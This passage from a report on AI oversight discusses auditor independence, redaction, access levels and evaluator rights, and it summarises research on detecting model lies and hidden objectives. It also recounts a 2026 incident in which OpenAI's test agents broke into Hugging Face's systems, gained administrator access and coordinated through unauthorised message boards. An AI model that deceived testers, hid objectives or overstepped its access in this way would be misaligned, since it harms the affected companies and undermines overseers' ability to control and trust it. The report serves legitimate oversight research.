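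Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They often chose a figure just below the limit, presumably to avoid attention. For airborne particles, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the re-checks.

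The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors joining the scheme.

By a rough calculation from these figures, about one in three readings that auditors reported as compliant under the old system was actually over the limit, compared with about one in twelve under the new system. The experiment measured *q* rather than its parts, because an auditor who never took a reading and one who took it and lied could submit the same report.

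Plants also polluted less once their auditors became more honest. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the researchers' own network. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest plants cleaned up because the Board was most likely to punish them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

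The researchers cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But the researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Re-checks have little effect if a plant can still dismiss an honest auditor, and without re-checks, an auditor may accept a higher fee without reporting more accurately.

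### How far the result transfers

Gujarat adopted only part of the reform. The Board began assigning auditors at random for a fixed fee across the state in 2015, but on-site re-checks had still not started in 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Officials gave no reason, but 3ie, which helped to fund the study, suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Auditors have much less to fear from cheating without re-checks, so the statewide system may not have matched the 80 per cent cut in false reports found in the study.

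An audit of an AI developer is harder to re-check than a pollution reading. A second team could repeat some tests of a model if the developer kept the same version and settings. But auditors must use judgment to decide whether the safety staff had real influence over a launch, and two honest auditors might disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the re-check could then reward auditors for giving the expected answer.

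Another difficulty is that only a few organisations can assess a frontier AI developer in depth, and many of their staff have worked for such a developer. Gujarat, by comparison, had 42 audit firms working on the sampled plants in the first year. Brundage and colleagues accept that a long waiting period for former employees could be too restrictive. They suggest that recent employees work on narrow technical tasks as subcontractors instead of leading audits, and that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company. Choosing auditors at random from three or four candidates would probably add little to such rules. Duflo and colleagues themselves suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business.

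The reform also does not appear to have led more plants to submit audits. Around 30 per cent of plants in both groups submitted no report in a given year, although the official penalty was closure. A developer allowed to decline an audit could avoid reporting in the same way.

Evidence from financial auditing in South Korea is mixed. Regulators sometimes chose the auditor for particular companies, and *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) found no sign that audits were better in those periods. In 2019 Korea introduced a broader system in which a company chooses its own auditor for six years and the regulator then appoints one for three. *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (Kim and Kim) found better reporting under this system. Both studies had to infer quality from patterns in company accounts,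 such as suspiciously smooth earnings, because there was no equivalent of the engineering colleges to establish whether the accounts were accurate.

Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that one such measure improved in the year before the regulator's auditor arrived. Companies argue that it improved because they expected a new auditor, no matter who chose it. They have an interest in saying so, but auditors and accountants plausibly take more care when someone new will soon read their files. If so, the prospect of a successor could serve as a kind of re-check on an AI auditor's work, even if nobody repeats the tests.

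Some researchers want AI auditors to be chosen and paid as auditors were in Gujarat. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the work. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) agrees that public appointment reduces conflicts of interest but warns that it can cause delays. It also warns that private auditors may get less access than a public authority would. In the model, a publicly appointed private auditor would have less reason to suppress findings but might make fewer of them if it had less access.

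### Seven rules compared

Changing how auditors are chosen and paid makes them more likely to record what they find. The rules in the table mostly cover what happens to a finding after auditors record it.

| Rule | Main effect in the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector reports directly to the committee | Lowers *s* | More people hold secrets |
| Deadlines | Lower *s* on the day the committee decides | Hurried conclusions |
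| The inspector may record disagreement | Lowers *s* for softened findings | Petty disputes |
| Marked redactions | Show where *s* may be high | Suspicion, and hints for attackers |
| A neutral judge of redactions | Lowers *s* and reduces harmless redactions | Delay |
| The committee samples raw evidence | Lets the committee estimate *s*, and deters suppression | Staff time, leaks and guarded records |
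| Protected staff channels | Raise *d* and get round *s* | False alarms |

### Getting findings to the committee

The simplest way to lower *s* is to remove the people who could withhold a finding. If the inspector sends the same report to the committee and the inspected body on the same day, nobody in between can edit or delay it. The inspected body should still be able to correct mistakes in a separate reply that leaves the inspector's text unchanged.

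Direct transmission makes leaks more likely because more people hold the full report. For illustration, if each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 8 per cent with eight readers and about 33 per cent with 40. This is why governments prefer small groups such as the Gang of Eight. A committee can reduce the risk by keeping technical details it does not need, such as the exact method of defeating a safeguard, in a confidential annex with fewer readers.

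A less visible drawback is that employees who expect legislators to read an inspector's report may stop recording their doubts and discuss them only in person, so the inspector finds less. In the example with 80 per cent detection and 50 per cent suppression, ending the suppression would still help the reader as long as detection stayed above 40 per cent. If detection fell to 60 per cent, a clean summary would leave a 4.3 per cent chance of a failing, compared with 6.3 per cent under suppression. This risk is therefore a reason to protect candid notes from wide circulation, but the effect would have to be very large to justify suppressing half the findings.

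Deadlines matter because a finding can't inform a decision that has already been made. Suppose an inspector makes findings steadily through the year, a minister takes six months to clear each one, and the committee meets in December to decide whether to change a law. Half of the year's findings will be missing, so *s* is 50 per cent that day even if the minister eventually releases everything. Cutting clearance to one month would reduce the chance that a failing exists despite a clean summary from 6.3 to 2.9 per cent.

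Deadlines are safer for passing findings on than for reaching them, since a time limit on an investigation can force a ruling before the inspector is sure of the evidence, as it did for Fox in January 2026. If the deadline applies only to passing findings on, the inspected body gains nothing by stalling the inspector. But the rule should specify what happens if nobody meets the deadline, ideally that the report goes to the committee anyway.

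The right to record disagreement addresses cases where a reviewer weakens a finding without deleting it, for example by changing "the company ignored repeated warnings" to "communication could be improved". If the inspector can attach a note saying that the summary does not fairly reflect the evidence, the committee at least knows to ask for the original. This right has to override any contract. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, warns that auditors may be obliged not to publicise shortcomings, and *Outsider Oversight* mentions nondisclosure agreements as one way companies can compromise auditors.

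Some inspectors will use this right to argue about wording, and the committee will spend time on disputes that don't matter. Others will never use it because they want to be hired again. The absence of a note is therefore weak evidence that an inspector is content, especially if the inspected company pays the inspector.

### Redactions and who judges them

Researchers have studied marked redactions in the important contracts that American companies file with the SEC. Companies are supposed to redact only information that is not material to investors and would harm the company competitively if disclosed. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (2022) found that share prices took longer to absorb information, and insiders traded more, after companies filed redacted contracts than after they filed unredacted ones. This suggests that at least some of the redacted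 information did matter to investors.

Companies may also redact for reasons unrelated to competitors. Yoo (2019), in *Do Firms Leave Workers in the Dark Before Wage Negotiations?*, found that companies redacted strategically when pay talks with unions were approaching. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022) reports that Tesla made almost 3,000 redactions over two quarters of 2017 in which it lost $955 million. This is only an anecdote, and Tesla may have signed unusually sensitive contracts at the time.

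Marked redactions seem to attract attention from overseers. Kolev, Lee and Neamtiu (2020) found that companies with redactions received more comment letters from the SEC and took longer to resolve them. The effect was stronger for letters about proprietary information, as one would expect if the redactions had prompted the questions. A committee could likewise use marked redactions to decide what to ask about.

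The drawbacks of marking deletions are fairly small. An attacker who sees a long deletion in a chapter on server security may learn that there is a weakness worth looking for, so it may sometimes be better to put the mark at the start of the chapter and give the committee its exact position privately. Readers may also become suspicious of innocent deletions. In the example, more than 85 per cent of the redacted clean summaries concealed no failing, so a mark is only a reason to ask a question. A short reason beside each mark, such as "personal data" or "security", would help readers decide which deletions to ask about.

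Someone still has to check whether the reasons given for redactions are true. Companies needed the SEC's permission to redact a contract until 2019, when the SEC dropped this requirement. They must still put brackets where they have removed information. Robert Jackson, an SEC commissioner who dissented, warned that companies would "feel more free to redact as they wish", according to the law firm Gibson Dunn.

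However, the old system had rarely blocked redactions. The Wake Forest Law Review reports that the SEC formally denied only one request between 2014 and 2018, and that companies withdrew another 1 per cent after the SEC judged the information too important to redact. Companies may have asked for less because they knew the SEC would check, but the review may also have become a formality.

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which reviews secret American government documents, has been much more willing to disagree. When an agency refuses to declassify a document and the requester appeals, the panel can overrule the agency by majority vote. Through the 2015 fiscal year, it reviewed over 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them, including 694 in full, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). In an early batch of appeals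 covering 62 documents, it voted to release 24 in full and parts of 21 others, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system.

These figures are good evidence that agencies often withhold more than they need to, and that an outsider with the power to overrule them can recognize when they do. They do not show that three-quarters of all secret material is harmless, because people appeal only when they think they might win. Unredacted adds that the panel's example has had little effect on some agencies. An agency that loses an appeal has to release the document but faces no other penalty, so it can keep making the same deletions in other documents.

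In the model, a good judge who restored half of the withheld findings would cut the chance of a failing behind a clean summary from 6.3 to 4.3 per cent. Removing harmless redactions would also make the remaining redaction marks more informative. Using a judge would add delay and let one more group of people know the secrets. A committee could limit both by sending the judge only the redactions it wants to challenge.

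### Sampling the evidence

A committee can't read everything an inspector reads, but it can choose a few files at random and compare them with the summaries. Suppose it checks one file in five, the same rate as in Gujarat, and always notices a suppressed finding when it opens the right file. The chance that *k* suppressed findings all go unnoticed is then 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 80 per cent for one finding, 33 per cent for five and 11 per cent for ten. Sampling is therefore good at catching habitual suppression but will usually miss a single cover-up.

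Marked redactions make sampling more efficient. If a committee has time to open 96 of the 960 files behind the clean summaries in the earlier example, a random sample will turn up about four of the 40 withheld findings. Choosing all 96 from the redacted reports will turn up about 12. Checking only redacted reports would be a mistake, however, because an organisation that noticed the pattern could stop marking its worst deletions.

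Sampling an inspector's files reveals what they found and left out, but it reveals much less about what they overlooked. Discovering that would require a repeat inspection, as the colleges did in Gujarat. A committee would need to hire specialists to repeat a few tests, and the inspected body would have to let them in.

Sampling is probably the most burdensome of the seven rules. The staff who do it need technical knowledge and, for secret material, clearance. They also become a target for anyone who wants to steal the evidence, so it is better for them to read files on the inspector's premises than to take copies. Because nobody knows which files they will open, everyone has a reason to write guardedly in all of them. The committee can reduce this effect by promising not to publish working notes or use them against junior staff, but only if employees believe the promise.

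### Hearing from staff

Employees can help with both terms of the model, since they may know about failings the inspector missed and findings someone suppressed. If employees report a quarter of all serious failings, whether or not the summary mentions them, they will reveal 15 of the 60 failings hidden when *q* is 40 per cent. The chance of a failing behind a clean summary will then drop from 6.3 to 4.8 per cent.

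Unlike inspectors in the model, employees sometimes raise false alarms. Some misunderstand what they have seen, and a few want revenge on a manager. If someone raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of the 900 sound organisations, the committee will receive 45 false alarms along with 25 true ones, so nearly two-thirds of the alarms will be false. An alarm is still far more informative than a random check, but someone has to investigate every case, and an innocent manager may spend months under suspicion.

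Staff will use a reporting channel only if they trust it. A manager who can identify a complainant can find reasons to deny that person a promotion, and even an employee who wins a case against the company may struggle to find similar work. An anonymous channel protects people better but makes it harder to ask them follow-up questions. A company may also respond to the channel by telling fewer employees about sensitive decisions, which reduces the number who could report a problem and may make the decisions worse.

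A complaint should not have to pass through the person it concerns, as the complaint about Gabbard did. The inspector is usually the best person to sort complaints because the inspector can look at the evidence, but the committee needs someone on its own staff who can receive complaints about the inspector.

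## How much access does an auditor of a frontier AI developer need?

An auditor's chance of detecting a failing depends first on what the auditor may examine, and the access needed varies with the claim being checked. An auditor needs little more than access to a chatbot to check whether it refuses a dangerous request. Checking whether a thief could copy the model behind it requires security records and conversations with staff, but not access to the chatbot.

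### Access to the model

Evaluators usually describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, they can send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access opens all of them, including the weights. These labels group together narrower kinds of access that a developer can grant or refuse separately.

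| Access | What it is | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The model's answers to prompts | What an ordinary user could obtain |
| Output probabilities | How likely the model thought each possible next word was | Which answers it nearly gave |
| Chain of thought | The working text that some models write before they answer | Whether it considered deceiving the user, or noticed a test |
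| Activations | The numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt | Information that the answer leaves out or contradicts |
| Weights | The stored parameters of the trained model | How the model works, without relying on the company to run it |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on examples the auditor chooses | What a determined misuser could bring out |
| Checkpoints and variants | Versions saved during development, or with safeguards switched off | What the model could do if its safeguards failed |

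People define the three labels differently. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) count output probabilities and the raw chain of thought as grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues include both in a package they call black-box. A contract or statute that promised "black-box access" would invite a dispute, so listing the items the auditor can access would be safer.

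### Access to the organisation

A company's other records are harder to put in order. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into four kinds. The paper covers internal auditors, who work for the company and report to its board, but an outside auditor would need the same evidence.

*Structural* information, such as organisation charts, policies and board minutes, shows who is supposed to decide what. *Procedural* information, such as operating procedures and system documentation, shows how the company has designed its controls. *Operational* information comes from interviews, incident records, internal messages and watching people work, and it shows whether staff follow the procedures. *Technical* information includes test results, system logs, security settings and the model itself.

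An auditor who sees only the first two kinds can tell whether a control looks well designed, but not whether it works. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures before its 2017 data breach, but it left known weaknesses unrepaired, and attackers exploited them. Gomez and colleagues also cite Boeing, where audits of work on the 737 MAX found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures.

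Some of the most useful records are relatively safe to share. Board minutes might embarrass a company but would rarely help anyone attack it, so a developer would have a weak argument for withholding them on security grounds. Gomez and colleagues consider structural information the clearest case for unrestricted access.

### Matching the access to the claim

The next table matches some common safety claims to the evidence an auditor would need, drawing on the lists in Brundage et al. and Gomez et al.

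| Claim | Access to the model | Access to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| The released system refuses dangerous requests | Outputs, with a generous limit on queries | Description of the safeguards and their known failures |
| The model would be little help in a cyberattack even without safeguards | Variants with safeguards off, chain of thought, fine-tuning | The company's own test methods and results |
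| The model does not deceive its testers or hide its abilities | Chain of thought, output probabilities, activations | Training records |
| The company tested the same model that it released | Several checkpoints and the released system | Testing logs and release records |
| The company has not secretly trained another large model | Not enough on its own | Full records of computing power, staff interviews |
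| The weights would be very hard to steal | Little or none | Access logs, security settings, incident records |
| Safety staff can stop a release | None | Minutes, sign-offs, internal messages, interviews in several teams |

An auditor with complete access to one model but no access to the organisation could not check the last three claims. Access to the organisation without access to the model is also risky, because a safety committee can follow every rule while relying on a test that failed to detect a dangerous ability.

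Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, since people keep discovering new ways around safeguards. Decision-making arrangements change more slowly, so an auditor might review them once a year and re-examine the model after every major update.

Documents alone can sometimes support a narrow conclusion. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing whether misusers could retrain an open model to do dangerous things, and recommended improvements without access to the weights. Such a review can establish that the test was well designed, but not that the company ran it properly or reported the result accurately.

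### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on access, time and methods. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| | Duration | Main access | Example of a conclusion | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; chain of thought and output probabilities; some documents and key staff | We found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from policy; any deliberate concealment |
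| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training data and logs; computing records; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | We repeated the company's tests, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; all training data; internal safety messages; authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered chips |
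| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; physical tests of hardware; several independent teams | The company complied, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This last group could include, for example, any company that in the past year has produced a system less than three months behind the best available.

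"Frontier AI Auditing", a January 2026 paper, estimates with great uncertainty that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle. The paper projects that AAL-2 will become practical by the middle of 2026, and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and funders begin investing soon.

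A committee should care most about the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, including its attestations about how it trained the model. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. A clean AAL-1 report on one system therefore provides very little information about the company that built it.

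If a company refuses a request without giving an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. This would discourage refusals even without a statutory right of access. They also want a fair process for settling disagreements.

The four levels are based on expert judgment about what each package of access should reveal. Nobody has run the same audit at all four levels and counted the failings found at each.

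### How researchers measured the value of access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) come closest to such a comparison in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated audits and varied compute, data (the number of queries or transcripts available) and access to the model's internals together.

A small neural network, called a probe, served as the auditor. It was trained on examples with known answers, then tested on new ones. Compute here means the probe's size, measured in parameters. Each combination of resources was run 64 times with different random choices.

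#### Estimating unfairness

In the first task, the probe estimated a model's *fairness gap*, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. If *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for person *x*, the gap is:

|average of *f*(*x*) in group 1 − average of *f*(*x*) in group 0|

Each model has only one gap, so the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding a wide gap in some and penalising it in others. The probe used 4 to 100 queries and had 500 to 200,000 parameters.

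Access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. One would expect access to matter little, because the gap is a property of the outputs, and an auditor who sees enough of them can compare their averages.

#### Catching a false answer

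In the second task, the auditor asked how the model responded to one input, and a dishonest developer reported its response to another. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. For each false answer, they chose a similar input on which the model gave the opposite classification with about the same confidence, so nothing about the answer itself looked odd.

They scored the probe by how well it separated false answers from honest ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the probe was given only the model's final prediction, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or number of queries. On average, adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the probe's score by 0.08, and adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably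 because it retained details of the input that later layers had lost.

These gains raised the average to only about 0.69, so even full access left many false answers undetected. Queries beyond about 100 per model added little, and a larger probe rarely helped.

#### Detecting lies

The third task used four language models that anyone can download, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then had to say whether a statement was true or false. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction.

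The average scores show the combined effect of access and data. The first figure follows from the gain the researchers report for extra data without internal access.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one internal layer helped slightly more than a 30-fold increase in the number of transcripts. Almost all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

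The value of access also depended on the model. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral using only the text of the replies, and full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21. A regulator that tested an access rule only on Gemma might conclude that access to internals hardly matters, which could be wrong for another model, such as Mistral.

### When can one resource replace another?

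Goyal and colleagues argue that auditors and companies could use these results to negotiate. A company that refuses to reveal a model's internals could offer more queries instead. This would be a good trade for a fairness audit. For lie detection, more queries would recover much of the loss on average, and on Mistral extra data could make up for the missing layers. An auditor who suspected the company of reporting false answers should refuse the offer, because no number of queries helped a probe that saw only final predictions.

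The third case is especially hard to handle in a contract. Outputs are enough if the company is honest, but an auditor often cannot tell from outputs alone whether it is. One reason to give auditors more access is therefore to let them check the other evidence.

### The limits of simulated audits

The researchers trained the probes on examples they had already labelled as honest or false. An auditor of a new frontier model would not have labelled examples of its real lies, and might have to use a probe trained on a different kind of deception. Goyal and colleagues tested their lie detectors on three unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the scores for Llama and Mistral fell below 0.5, so the probe was useless.

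When the probe had access to internal layers, extra transcripts usually lowered its score on unfamiliar lies, probably because it had learned the peculiarities of the lies in its training set. An auditor with deep access could therefore be confidently wrong, so they would need to test any lie detector on several kinds of lie before relying on it.

The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, which are very different from frontier models. In the second task, the false answers came with genuine internal data for the wrong input, but a more determined developer might fake the internal data too. The charts also show the best of 64 runs, which an auditor with one attempt should not expect to match. However, better methods might achieve more with the same resources. The exact trade-offs between resources are unlikely to hold elsewhere, but the finding that different claims need different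 resources probably will.

The experiments also leave out most of the organisation. An auditor cannot use a probe to interview an engineer or discover that meeting minutes are missing, so the results do not measure the value of staff interviews or decision records.

### The auditing game

A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues came closer to a real investigation because people, rather than probes, searched a language model for an objective that its makers had hidden in it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

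This supports deeper access for finding a problem that nobody has described in advance, which the simulations hardly test, but one contest is too little evidence for a general rule. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show which mattered more. If the training data was enough, an auditor could perhaps have found the objective without access to the weights, which developers most want to protect. Goyal and colleagues also cite research in which lie detectors with access to a model's internals only slightly outperformed those without.

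### The case for limiting access

Developers worry mainly about theft. Someone who copies the weights of a frontier model can run it without safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and produced a matrix of the security risks that each kind of access creates, rated low, medium or high. The risks include theft of the model, reconstruction of the methods behind it, tampering, stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends. They looked only at private evaluators and independent researchers, not government inspectors, and call the ratings indicative.

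They found that every kind of access carries some risk. Even someone with black-box access can collect a model's answers in bulk and use them to train an imitation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this. They found access to queries and to evaluation results the least risky overall, and permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous, since an intruder could remove a safeguard or plant a hidden flaw that affected every later user. Training data could help a competitor rebuild the model, and evaluation results could show an attacker which safeguards are weak.

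There is little evidence that auditors in particular cause such harm. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are theoretical and that their examples, several of which concern criminals, employees or contractors, do not necessarily involve evaluators. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in emphasising these risks, but the report recommends protections that match the specific danger rather than a general restriction.

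An auditor could often get the necessary evidence without the riskiest access. Looking for signs of lying requires the model's activations but not a copy of its weights, and the experiments suggest that one layer may provide most of the benefit, at least for familiar lies. The company could run the auditor's fine-tuning examples on a separate copy of the model, so that mistakes or sabotage wouldn't reach customers. The most secret documents could stay in a *clean room*, a closed environment from which nobody can export anything. The auditor's accounts should expire automatically when the work ends.

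Trade secrets need some different protections. An auditor who works for several developers could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Companies planning a merger face a similar problem. They often use a separate team that may read confidential material but takes no part in decisions where that material would give an unfair advantage.

Privacy matters most when auditors want users' conversations or training data. Auditors can often work with a sample, or with records that omit names. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but the auditor then has to trust the summary without seeing the evidence.

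Security measures can also weaken an audit. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators log and review evaluation sessions, and that developers look for suspicious patterns in queries. But a developer that reads an auditor's queries learns what the test contains and can prepare the next model for it. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that stop the developer from observing or influencing tests. The two aims might be compatible if an independent custodian held the logs and opened them only after a suspected breach. Specialised hardware could also keep the model secret from the auditor and the test secret from the developer, but trials with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have so far used only small systems not in commercial use.

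### What only insiders can assemble

Some of the most useful evidence is not in any document. Gomez and colleagues note that operational records contain tacit knowledge about how teams adapt, bypass or reinterpret controls under pressure. An employee may know that everyone ignores a certain alert because it goes off so often, while an outsider reading the procedure would see only that someone is assigned to answer it.

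Outside auditors also tend to lack deep knowledge of a company's systems and safety culture, so they may not know which records to request. Internal auditors can map each risk. For a cyberattack using the company's model, they would trace every step from first misuse to final harm, identify the control meant to stop each step, and find out which team runs it. In an illustrative plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days to audit the tests for dangerous cyber abilities, another 100 for the filters that block harmful answers, and 80 for the company's response to incidents. An outside team on a three-week AAL-1 audit would not have time to do all this from scratch.

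Internal auditors work for the company they examine, which is the obvious objection to relying on them. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material could then stay with internal staff, while the outsiders rely on structured answers to their questions. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but the outsiders would again depend on what employees chose to tell them. An inspector could start from the internal auditors' map and findings, then check a sample against the original records.

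The records an auditor needs may no longer exist. In one of the paper's hypothetical audit findings, a company following its ordinary retention rules has deleted the conversations it needed to investigate an incident. A right of access would not recover them, so the company would also need to have a duty to keep safety records long enough for an auditor to read them.

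## What access and publication rights have AI developers given outside evaluators?

Frontier AI developers gave some outside evaluators unusually deep access in 2026, but not as much as Anthropic and OpenAI had promised. In September, the heads of both companies pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. OpenAI announced its first agreements of this kind in November, but one of the evaluators involved says its access does not fit that description.

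### Testing models before release

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo is an evaluator that specialises in *scheming*, an AI model's attempts to work covertly against its developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a somewhat better practice, in which outsiders have tested early versions of the company's models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined deception, offensive cyber abilities and how well the model could plan laboratory work, among other subjects.

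In early 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, tried assessing companies instead of individual model releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, whose readers did not know what had been left out.

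### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation by two employees of the AI safety non-profit METR and the chief scientist of another, Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms.

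The parties reached their agreement on 29 July and limited the investigation to seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question, which was fair because many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

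OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, although it had said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the system that the agents later used to communicate. The investigators could not check this because it was also out of scope. Their findings are therefore not a full account of what went wrong, just as the IAEA's conclusions about Iraq did not cover undeclared sites.

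The day before the agreement, METR published its view of what such an investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises METR's requirements, which differ considerably from what OpenAI provided.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
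| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. This made sense for security, but it prevented anyone outside the company from testing whether the model would do the same again, or something worse.

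### The transcripts that came late

The investigators originally had two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August, making six days in all.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this selection in their draft reports. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. These were chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check whether important agents were still missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their set included the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity.

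The additional material changed the investigators' understanding of events. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. The agent with that name had usually organised much of the others' work. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public account would have relied on less than a quarter of the transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but they had no right to return. A company with more to hide could have refused them further access after receiving their first draft.

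The three investigators had only six days, or about one person-day for every 72 transcripts, and many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. The Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

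The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They could not have analysed the material in time without this help, so they depended on OpenAI for their tools as well as their evidence.

### What OpenAI vouched for and what it removed

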